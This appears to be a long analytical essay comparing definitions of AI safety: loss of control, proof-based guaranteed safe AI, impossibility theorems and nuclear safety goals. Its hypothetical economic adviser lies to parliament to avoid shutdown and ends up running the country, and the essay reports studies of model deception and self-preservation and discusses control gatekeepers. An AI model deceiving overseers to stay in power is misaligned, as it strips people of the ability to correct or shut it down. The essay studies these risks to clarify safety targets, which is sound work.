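In Carlsmith's sense, people lose control when rogue behaviour spreads so far, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AI systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. A single rogue act is not yet a loss of control. He prefers "loss of control" to "AI takeover", which suggests a single coordinated plot. Many AI systems with different goals could go rogue separately, keep competing with one another and still end up with all the power, just as humans became the dominant species without any group of them planning it.

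Other definitions cover less extreme events. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". If a hospital spent an afternoon unable to shut down its AI scheduling system, that might meet the first definition but not the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys such definitions, finds them too diverse to yield a common one, and proposes three degrees of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises these degrees by severity and by how hard the consequences are to interrupt. Carlsmith's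 definition covers only the worst degree, in which the harm is both severe and lasting.

He also excludes misuse and voluntary transfers of power, which many people would expect "safety" to cover. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it tries to, it has not gone rogue, because it is doing what its designers intended. If people hand their companies, courts and armies to AI systems without being manipulated or coerced, and those systems never go rogue, nobody has lost control in Carlsmith's sense, though he says the result could still be bad. Since his definition counts the cult's AI as safe, "control" would probably be a better word for what he means, and he accepts in a footnote that it might be.

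### Why the target is so narrow

Carlsmith separates Safety from Benefits, by which he means access to the main good things superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases, whether or not anyone uses that access. He calls Safety without Benefits a "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if necessary. FLI's prohibition would probably lead to this outcome, at least while it lasted. As Carlsmith defines it, solving the alignment problem requires people to achieve both Safety and Benefits, build superintelligent agents, and become able to use their main abilities safely.

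Safety in this sense does not require what Carlsmith calls complete alignment, in which an AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after reflecting for as long as they liked. Carlsmith thinks that people can limit what the AI is able to do, give it rules such as "don't lie", and keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. An AI that is honest and accepts dismissal can be useful without a perfect understanding of the good life. One traditional argument holds that complete alignment is necessary because nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence, so it would pursue its goals to an extreme, and even slightly wrong goals would lead to a worthless future. Carlsmith does not take any of these steps for granted.

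Carlsmith's later talk, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), describes this as the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem. He has two further reasons for keeping it narrow. First, he thinks researchers have often confused how to stop AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways with how to make things go well once AI systems have power. Second, he writes that "it is not for us to solve the whole future." He wants people to get safe, superintelligent help with the problems that come next, including how to make the next generation of AI safe, so that they don't need to settle everything in advance.

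Carlsmith's modest definition doesn't specify how long humanity must keep control. He acknowledges that a careful company could solve the alignment problem in his sense while a careless competitor's rogue AI was already loose, and that humanity could lose control a year later. He also sets no limit on how probable a loss of control may be. His definition therefore specifies a harm but is not a complete safety target.

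### Four verdicts on an economic adviser

Suppose a country with an economy of $1 trillion a year appoints a superintelligent economic adviser. The adviser can only recommend policies, such as changes to taxes, spending and interest rates. Ministers cannot understand its reasoning, but its early advice worked so well that they now always take it. Parliament can vote to switch the adviser off at any time.

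People might call this adviser safe because it causes no catastrophic harm, because it does not lead to a loss of control, because they can always stop it, or because it does what they would endorse on reflection. Depending on what happens next, the adviser may meet some of these definitions but not others.

In one possible future, the adviser recommends a new currency and accurately reports a 1% chance that it will collapse. Keeping the old currency would be riskier, and citizens who understood everything would choose the new one. The new currency collapses, and thousands of people die in the shortages that follow.

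In another, the adviser falsely predicts a depression whenever parliament considers switching it off, though its designers forbade it to lie. It ends up running the country, and runs it so well that citizens who knew about the lies would be glad it had not been switched off.

Or the adviser never lies, but after 30 years nobody else knows how to draw up a budget, and switching it off would stop wage and pension payments within a week. Citizens understand this and think the trade-off is worth it.

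Finally, the adviser might be honest, and the finance ministry might keep enough trained staff to replace it. The adviser's recommendations double incomes, but together they empty the country's villages. Nobody foresees this, and people would have refused the recommendations if they had known.

| What happens | No catastrophic harm | No loss of control | Can always be stopped | Endorsed on reflection |
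|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest gamble ends in collapse | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The adviser lies to stay in charge | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Nobody else can run the economy | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| The villages empty unnoticed | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

Each future is unsafe under only one definition, so meeting any three definitions does not guarantee meeting the fourth. The second row applies Carlsmith's definition somewhat loosely, because he would call the loss of one country a partial loss of control, though he would still want to prevent it.

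The first definition depends heavily on where the threshold is. If a catastrophe means billions of dollars in damage, a policy mistake that costs this country 1% of a year's output counts as one, and finance ministers already make mistakes that large without AI. Slow harm can be much larger and attract less attention. If the adviser keeps growth at 2% a year when 3% was possible, nobody will see a disaster at any point, but after 50 years the country will be almost 40% poorer than it could have been.

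"Can always be stopped" is ambiguous. Parliament's switch works in the second future, but its members do not know they have a reason to use it. In the third, they could use it only with ruinous consequences. In its list of accidental losses of control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes a similar case in which people become so dependent on AI systems that they are "unable to collectively decide to shut them off". Stopping a system also does not undo what it has done. Parliament could switch the adviser off after the currency collapsed, but the shortages would continue.

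Under Carlsmith's definition, unlike the others, whether the adviser counts as safe depends on how it got its power. That is hard to judge in the second and third futures, where ministers receive the same warning that switching the adviser off would be disastrous. The warning is a lie in one future and true in the other, so ministers who have to apply the definition but cannot check the warning don't know which future they are in.

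Researchers might try to discover this by testing the adviser before anyone appoints it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in models available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, a phrase that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Several studies found models deceiving people, but mostly in artificial settings, and no study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. A realistic test of the adviser would require a country willing to obey it, and Uuk and colleagues say that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties.

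Avoiding a loss of control is not always good, either. Carlsmith accepts that a rogue AI might have better values than a dictator who would otherwise control it. He also thinks AI systems may have moral status, in which case some ways of controlling them would be unjust. He assumes only that it is better, on balance, for people to know how to prevent rogue behaviour.

### Losing control without being disobeyed

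Nobody disobeys an order in the third future, yet people have lost something most of them would call control. Uuk and colleagues call this a passive loss of control and leave it out of their review. In an active loss of control, AI systems work against human oversight. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an account in which control can disappear gradually, through "drift, dependency, and the displacement of human participation", without any single event that marks the loss. If this is a likely way for people to lose their influence over the future, Carlsmith's definition excludes a large part of the problem.

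*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if people flood the courts with fake evidence generated by AI, judges become less able to reach correct verdicts. AI far below superintelligence can cause losses like this, and Chin and colleagues say that it already does.

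They also insist that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goals. In the third future, ministers have lost control of the budget, while citizens may still be getting what they most want. In the fourth, villagers have lost control of where they live, although the ministers are getting the growth they asked for. This describes both cases better than Carlsmith's definition does, but it would be hard to use as a safety target. Chin and colleagues count an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy as an example of misalignment that can reduce control. A target that ruled out every such loss would rule out most software, so a usable target would have to specify whose control matters, over which goals, and how much they may lose.

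Carlsmith replies that a voluntary transfer of power can also do harm but is a separate problem. He adds that giving AI systems power makes rogue behaviour more effective, since an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work can more easily sabotage that work. Anyone who adopts his target therefore also has some reason to limit dependence on AI.

This is a fair defence of studying the problems separately, but a lot depends on the word "voluntary". Carlsmith counts a choice as voluntary if nobody manipulated or coerced the people making it, but competition can leave people with little choice even then. The ministers in the third future were neither deceived nor coerced, but a minister who ignored the adviser might have lost the next election, and a country that didn't use an adviser might have fallen behind its neighbours. Parliament agreed to each step but never to the whole transfer.

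One participant in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient to prevent this kind of loss. A reply points to corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction. A corrigible adviser could warn ministers that their staff were losing skills and help train replacements. But ministers would still have to act on the warning, and they would have little incentive to do so while incomes were rising.

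### What ants could ask of people

All four definitions assume that people can say what they want from a much more intelligent system, or at least what they want it to avoid. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts this. He imagines that ants somehow succeeded in aligning humans with the ants' interests, and describes the results in a series of invented memoirs by humans who serve them.

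In the first memoir, humans help with tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. The humans never develop medicine, and the colonies die of disease. In the second, humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed them on huge farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this and could not understand it even if told. In a later memoir, humans understand disease but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug.

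The economic adviser most resembles the humans in the fourth memoir, who may give the ants information but may not intervene. They tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infection, so a fungus kills the ants. The ministers get more help than the ants did because they follow advice they don't understand, but they give up the human judgement that made an adviser look safer than a ruler. With any system that can only advise, people can keep that judgement only by limiting themselves to advice they can check, and they then lose much of the benefit.

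Conitzer's last memoir is about endorsement on reflection. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It concludes that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer is not sure that the Council's question means anything, because an ant that could understand the options would have to be a different kind of creature. The Council might decide simply to maximise the ants' pleasure, but that would mainly reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

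Conitzer considers the objection that people, unlike ants, have language and science, and with enough time and help might understand any particular decision well enough to contribute to it. He is unconvinced, noting that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its development. He is more sympathetic to the idea that researchers have a weaker kind of AI in mind, such as one that is much faster than people or better at engineering but not beyond human understanding. He says the researchers' methods may be useful for such a system, but they should be clear about which kind they mean.

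Carlsmith can accept much of this, since he aims only at the least capable system that would count as superintelligent. He would then use its help to decide whether building anything more capable was safe. His target is also easier to specify in instructions. Ants could not describe a good future for themselves, but "don't destroy the nest" uses only concepts they have. Most of Carlsmith's list likewise uses concepts people have. For example, people understand what it means for a machine to refuse to shut down.

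Manipulation is the hard case, because a superintelligent adviser might influence ministers in ways that nobody has thought of or named. Carlsmith expects that well-aligned AI will have to extend human concepts such as manipulation in ways that people would endorse. Avoiding loss of control then also relies on endorsement on reflection to settle difficult cases. It relies on it much less than complete alignment does, but Conitzer's doubts about it still apply.

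### Where the adviser ends

Another objection comes from safety engineering. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Austin Long (2026), a PhD student among safety researchers at the University of York, explains that engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system, usually with the parts the designer controls inside and everything else in the environment. If the boundary is too small, some of the designer's risks go unaddressed, and if it is too big, the designer has to answer for risks they cannot control. Engineers then specify the operating domain and usually consider only harm from intended use. Long argues that anyone who tries to apply such methods to advanced AI immediately meets the unsolved scientific problems studied in agent foundations, a theoretical field concerned with what agents and goals are.

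The economic adviser's boundary is hard to draw. A boundary around the software alone leaves out the ministers, and a bad recommendation is dangerous because they obey it. Including the ministers, parliament and the banks brings in people the developer has no authority over. Even the software may have no obvious boundary. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models shared discoveries between test runs that were supposed to be independent. It asks whether "the agent" was the model, one running copy, the copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group, and each answer suggests a different fix.

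The operating domain is no easier to specify. The developer can test the adviser on data from the present economy, but within a few years the adviser will be working in an economy that its own advice has helped to change. The harm is also disputable, since some people consider the empty villages a serious loss and others consider them a normal part of economic growth.

Engineers might answer that they need a useful boundary rather than a uniquely correct one, and that they can redraw it as they learn more. Long's own description partly supports them, because he says that safety assurance runs from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. Carlsmith's definition also avoids part of the problem. If rogue AI systems end up with all the power, it makes little difference whether they count as one agent or a thousand. He thinks how easily they can coordinate and whether they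 have similar goals matter more.

But this helps mainly with judging what has already happened. An inspector who has to approve the adviser before it starts work needs to know which system to test and under which conditions, and the claim that "humans will stay in charge" specifies neither. Long's objection is therefore stronger against safety claims that use Carlsmith's definition than against the definition itself.

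### Vague edges and clear cases

Carlsmith's general answer to complaints about vagueness is that a definition can leave borderline cases unclear and still settle the ones that matter. He says typical losses of control are "flagrant". They mostly involve violence, threats or gross manipulation, and almost anyone who watched them would know that something had gone horribly wrong.

Carlsmith gives the example of a company whose rules, taken literally, require its AI to lie about its safety features when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. Nobody at the company considered this situation when writing the rules, so it may be impossible to say what the company intended. But if the rules taken literally required the AI to kill everyone, that would clearly be unintended. Carlsmith adds that borderline cases often matter less. An act counts as borderline manipulation partly because it is less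 obviously bad than the clear cases.

This is a good reply to the objection that "loss of control" is too vague to mean anything. It also supports some useful rules. For example, a regulator can prohibit an AI from copying itself out of a laboratory without first deciding exactly where persuasion becomes manipulation.

The reply is less convincing for systems like the economic adviser. The adviser has enormous influence in all four futures, and little of its behaviour would look flagrant to the people watching. Carlsmith concedes that some edge cases might have existential stakes. He says people may have to decide in advance what they want in those cases, or build AI systems that would reflect on the question as people would have done.

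Vague boundaries do little damage to a rule when people seldom go near them, but training could make them matter more by leading a capable system to search for whatever its evaluators will accept. If developers penalise the adviser for every lie they detect, they will discourage obvious lies, but the adviser could still score well with lies they miss or with true statements chosen to mislead.

Carlsmith's test also requires observers to recognise what they are watching. The anteater farms would have horrified the ants, but the ants had no way of knowing what a farm was. Flagrant misbehaviour can show that the adviser is unsafe, but the ministers cannot infer safety from its absence, because an honest adviser and a sufficiently skilful liar would look the same to them.

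## Safety as a mathematically proved property

Tests may not reveal that an AI adviser is lying, because a skilful liar might recognise them. A mathematical proof could cover every situation that a model of the world allows, including situations nobody has tested. Some researchers therefore want developers to replace the vague word "safe" with a specification, a precise, checkable statement of what a system must or must not do, and then prove that the system meets it.

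### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this approach. Its 17 authors include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who later supported the call to prohibit superintelligence. The paper argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors do, and that testing alone cannot demonstrate it. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

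A guaranteed safe system needs a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. The world model describes how the system's outputs change the world. Without one, a developer can prove only facts about the outputs, such as that an AI economic adviser never recommends a tax above 50%. Proving that unemployment will stay below 10% requires a model of the economy. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

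The world model, the specification and the guarantee can each be weaker or stronger. At level 0, the developer has no world model. Higher levels use simulators that nobody can interpret, then causal models that human experts have fully audited, then models that provably follow from the laws of physics. At level 5 the developer needs no world model, because the system must meet its specification in every possible world. The weakest option for the specification is to have none. Stronger options rely on the intuitions of human judges, then on hand-written rules for narrow properties, and the strongest specifies everything that people might want in any context. For the guarantee, the developer may have no figure for the risk, an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation, a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that the system never fails.

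A high grade on one part does not make up for a low grade on another. For example, a flawless proof about a bad simulator is still poor evidence of safety.

### A drone that must stay outside a fence

Suppose a company flies parcels by drone past an airfield with a straight boundary fence. The regulator requires the chance of a drone crossing the fence to be at most 1 in 10,000 per flight. An AI navigator that nobody fully understands chooses the route.

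The company flies its drone only on calm days. The company's world model has three parts: the drone's reading of its distance from the fence is wrong by at most 3 metres, its motors can drive it at 20 metres per second in any direction, and the wind carries it at up to 15 metres per second.

A simple controller sits between the navigator and the motors. Once a second, it reads the distance to the fence. If the reading is below 40 metres, the controller flies the drone directly away from the fence at full speed for the next second. Otherwise, the navigator can steer in any direction.

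The proof considers one second at a time, starting with the drone at least 2 metres outside the fence.

1. If the reading is 40 metres or more, the true distance is at least 37. Motors and wind together can bring the drone at most 35 metres closer in a second, which leaves at least 2.
2. If the reading is below 40 metres, the motors carry the drone away at 20 metres per second and the wind pushes it back at no more than 15. It ends the second at least 5 metres farther out than it began.
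3. In both cases the drone is still at least 2 metres outside, so the same argument applies to the next second, and to every second after that.

The proof doesn't depend on how the navigator works. The navigator could be brilliant, broken or malicious, and the drone would still stay outside the fence. This is the most attractive feature of the approach for highly capable AI, because people may be able to understand a controller long before they understand the system it restrains.

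The regulator asked for a probability, and that has to come from somewhere else. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Suppose weather records put the chance of a gust above 15 metres per second at 1 in 10 million for any second of a calm day, and the other two assumptions always hold. For a flight of 600 seconds,

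> (1 − 0.0000001)^600 ≈ 0.99994

so the chance of crossing the fence is at most about 6 in 100,000, and the company meets its target. With 1,000 flights a day, that limit still allows about 22 crossings a year.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Under the world model, the controller keeps the drone at least 2 metres outside | Proved |
| The distance reading is wrong by at most 3 metres | Assumed, from tests of the receiver |
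| The motors always deliver 20 metres per second | Assumed, from maintenance records |
| Stronger gusts come in at most 1 second in 10 million | Assumed, from weather records |
| The drone will not drop a parcel on somebody | Neither proved nor assumed |

Supporting the figure for gusts at 95% confidence takes about 30 million seconds of calm-day records without a stronger gust, which is nearly a year's worth. Gusts also come in clusters, so those seconds are weaker evidence than 30 million independent trials would be. If the true rate is 1 in a million, the limit rises to 6 in 10,000 and the company can no longer show that it meets the target, although every step of the proof is still correct. The theory behind a world model can also be wrong.

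The wind in this example may do anything up to 15 metres per second, and the controller has to cope with all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing what each person might do and proving the system safe in every case. That could work for the pilot of another drone, whose motors limit what the pilot can do. It works badly for the economic adviser. If citizens may respond to a tax in any physically possible way, every policy has some response that would wreck the economy, and the verifier will approve nothing. If the model includes only plausible responses, someone has to decide which are plausible, and the guarantee then depends on an economic forecast.

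Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as the drone company's does for gusts, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This prevents overconfidence, but a model of an economy might be so uncertain that it could guarantee very little. The second is that an AI that could reliably carry out a dangerous plan would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker than the other two, because an AI's skill at prediction does not give inspectors a model they can read. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour. The third is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them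 explicit, which a bare promise of safety does not.

### What AI has proved about software

It is much easier to prove things about computer programs than about economies, because programs follow exact rules. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, has existed for decades, but it was too expensive for most software. Its best-known achievement is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

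Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make proofs cheap to write. A language model may invent nonsense while it looks for a proof, but a proof checker, a small program, rejects every invalid step, and the model has to try again. People can therefore accept a proof from a model they do not trust.

Less than a year later, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs and watch for crashes, and turned them into theorems that cover every input up to a certain size, not just the inputs tried. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает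 технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

The theorems prove a narrow property. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Within those limits, the program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that unpacks compressed files could meet this specification and still return the wrong file every time. OpenNET adds that the proofs exclude problems from running several threads at once, linking to other code while the program runs, and faulty hardware.

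Claude proved a fuller property for one piece of code, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. No proof could establish that this description matched the software people use, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known borderline cases.

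Google DeepMind published a more ambitious result in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved central security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for the chip. Nobody has to read the proof, because the checker has verified it. But an error in the specifications or chip rules could make the whole proof irrelevant to what users care about.

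Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells help with those choices, which gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the Signal figures support it.

These results are very good for computer security, and some of them help with AI safety, since an AI agent cannot escape through a software flaw that does not exist. But the proofs AI has produced here are about ordinary programs, and none is about how Claude itself will behave. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from rules that somebody wrote, and nobody has a specification of good behaviour to check those numbers against.

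### ARIA changes course

Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple first led, was meant to be the largest test of whether proof can restrain powerful AI. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks the AI's outputs much as the controller checks the drone's navigator.

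The programme has since dropped much of this plan. ARIA (2025) cancelled the machine-learning part because it expected many of the capabilities it had planned to fund to be developed anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027.

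This is a sensible response to fast progress, but success would no longer show that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a superintelligence. Secure software for power grids would be valuable whether or not such a guarantee is possible. Even for a neural network that controls a power grid, Ammann warns that a direct proof of stability may not be feasible. The programme is looking at certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, so that AI can search for them and a small trusted program can check them.

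Ammann also wants specifications to come close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection". This again requires working out what people would endorse, a hard problem that a better proof checker will not solve.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers think it is impossible in principle to prove that such an AI is safe. Their arguments start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program and every input.

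Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply it to harm.

1. Suppose a checker could always determine, in a finite time, whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
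4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. No algorithm can do that for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it has little to do with harm or superintelligence, and would work equally well if the routine printed the letter Q. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Its proof similarly puts an arbitrary program T in front of one that has the property, so that the combined program has the property only if T stops.

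Each of these theorems concerns a single algorithm that must give the right answer about *every* program, so people can still prove facts about particular programs. The drone's controller is one such program, and the proof of what it does took three short steps. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with about 40 tiny programs, each with five internal states. Experts believed these programs would never stop but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved whether each program of that size stops, and a computer checked the proof, though no algorithm can do this for programs of all sizes.

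A verifier can also answer "don't know". Developers could then run only the programs it approves and discard the rest, including some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues rule this out by definition. They count a machine as containable only if the control strategy both stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A regulator needs only the first of these conditions, provided the verifier approves enough programs to be useful.

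They consider verifying restricted kinds of program, but reject this for superintelligence because they argue that such a machine would use a programming language that can express any algorithm and would take the state of the world as its input. The first reason is weak, since seL4's developers wrote it in such a language and still verified it. The second is better, but it is a practical objection about the complexity of the world, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

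*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, as it defines these terms. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving any problem that a person can provably solve. An earlier version of the paper used "safe" for accurate and "artificial general intelligence" for human-level reasoning, which made the result sound more alarming.

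In the simplest case, the system A always answers or abstains. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G that queries A about whether G will stop. If A answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A answers yes, its answer is false. If it answers no, G stops, so that answer is also false. An accurate A must therefore abstain, and then G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer, so it fails on a problem that a person can solve. The full proof extends this to systems that may run forever or answer at random. Panigrahy and Sharan also find a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of firm answers.

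G does the opposite of what A outputs, whatever the person says, so the person's advantage in this story has nothing to do with intelligence. Similarly, if we ask Jones, "Will you answer no to this question?", Jones is the only one who cannot give the right answer. The person's proof also depends on assuming that A is accurate. A system that failed only on puzzles about itself could still do every job in the economy.

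Accuracy is also a strange definition of safety. A system that always says "don't know" is perfectly accurate, so it would count as safe even if it were connected to a missile. The drone's navigator could be wrong about the weather all day and still keep the drone inside the fence. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions of the three terms may be compatible and useful. Their theorem rules out an oracle that people trust completely and that can answer every question people can, but few plans for safe AI require one.

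A more practical worry is that a system may change after it is checked. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that people can check one fixed version of a general system, but argues that no algorithm can extend that check to whatever changes the system makes to itself. Using a second AI as supervisor would not help, since it would need checking too. The theorem does not apply if developers block every change that does not come with its own proof. But the system then cannot improve in ways nobody can verify, and a competitor may not accept that limit.

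### Writing "no serious harm" as a specification

Specifying the property to prove is a bigger obstacle than the impossibility theorems. Most people would want a highly capable system to do no serious harm to anyone, and nobody knows how to state that mathematically.

A first attempt at a specification might be "no person dies because of the system's advice". "Because" requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Keeping the old currency was riskier, so the adviser's new currency could pass under that rule even though thousands of people died when it collapsed. That may be the right verdict, but a baseline other than doing nothing could reverse it. The specification would also have to cover injury, poverty and grief, and settle how much of one harm outweighs another.

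Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say a developer would need a very detailed world model to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

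One of their intermediate grades states the overall rule in logic and uses a trained neural network to recognise concepts such as "injured person". This makes the specification checkable, but the proof covers only what the network recognises as an injury. Developers would have to test the network in the ordinary way, and a capable system searching for plans that pass the check might find ones that cause injuries the network misses.

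*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* takes the criticism further, arguing that formal verification works on complete sets of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with complete rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. One commenter replies that scientists are already translating their theories into languages that proof checkers can read. That helps with the rules but not with the data. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even with perfect physics, nobody could tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

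Supporters of the approach argue more convincingly that useful specifications can be much narrower than "no serious harm". Dalrymple and colleagues propose limiting how dangerous the molecules from an automated medical laboratory may be, and requiring an autonomous car to drive lawfully. These specifications are proxies for harm, and engineers already write similar ones for robots and medical devices.

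Narrow specifications are most convincing where harm can only happen through something that people control and can describe exactly. The company with the AI payments agent could ask its bank to prove that no payment above £50,000 can leave the account, whatever the agent sends. This would partly address the earlier worry that a clever agent might find a flaw in the bank's software. But the proof would cover only the software, so the agent could still persuade the clerk to approve a false payee.

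Nobody can prove that a list of narrow specifications is complete. A laboratory could prove that its equipment will never make any of 1,000 known dangerous molecules, but the proof would not cover a new one that a highly capable AI might design.

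## How nuclear regulators put a number on an undefined standard

Nuclear engineers also cannot prove that they have listed every way a reactor might fail. They still estimate how often reactors will have serious accidents, and American regulators compare those estimates with numerical goals. Congress told regulators in 1954 to protect the public adequately but did not define "adequately", and regulators adopted the numerical goals in 1986.

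### "Adequate protection"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to license a reactor only if it would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress left the commission to use its technical expertise to decide what the phrase meant in practice, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC, which Congress created in 1974 to take over the work, operates under the same wording.

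In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* that the Atomic Energy Commission could issue a provisional construction permit on "reasonable assurance" of safety, but would have to make a positive finding of adequate protection before the reactor could run. The reactor, Fermi 1 near Detroit, got its licence. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

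At that time the commission had no way to calculate how likely a meltdown was. Its engineers imagined a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required each plant to cope with them. They also required defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that a single failure would not expose the public to radiation. A plant either passed or failed this review, and nobody calculated how much risk remained in a plant that passed.

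Some engineers wanted a numerical safety standard. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, suggested setting an acceptable frequency for each size of radioactive release. In 1973 the American commission's staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). But nobody yet had a method for showing that a plant met such a standard.

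### Working out the chance of a meltdown

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the plant's safeguards, and calculate how often each path ends in damage. They draw these paths as a branching diagram called an event tree. A fault tree works backwards from one failure, such as a loss of emergency power, to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

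Suppose an imaginary plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. It then needs one of its two diesel generators to keep cooling water moving. Each generator has a 2% chance of failing for reasons of its own. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both. The fault tree gives the chance of losing emergency power:

> 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.0014

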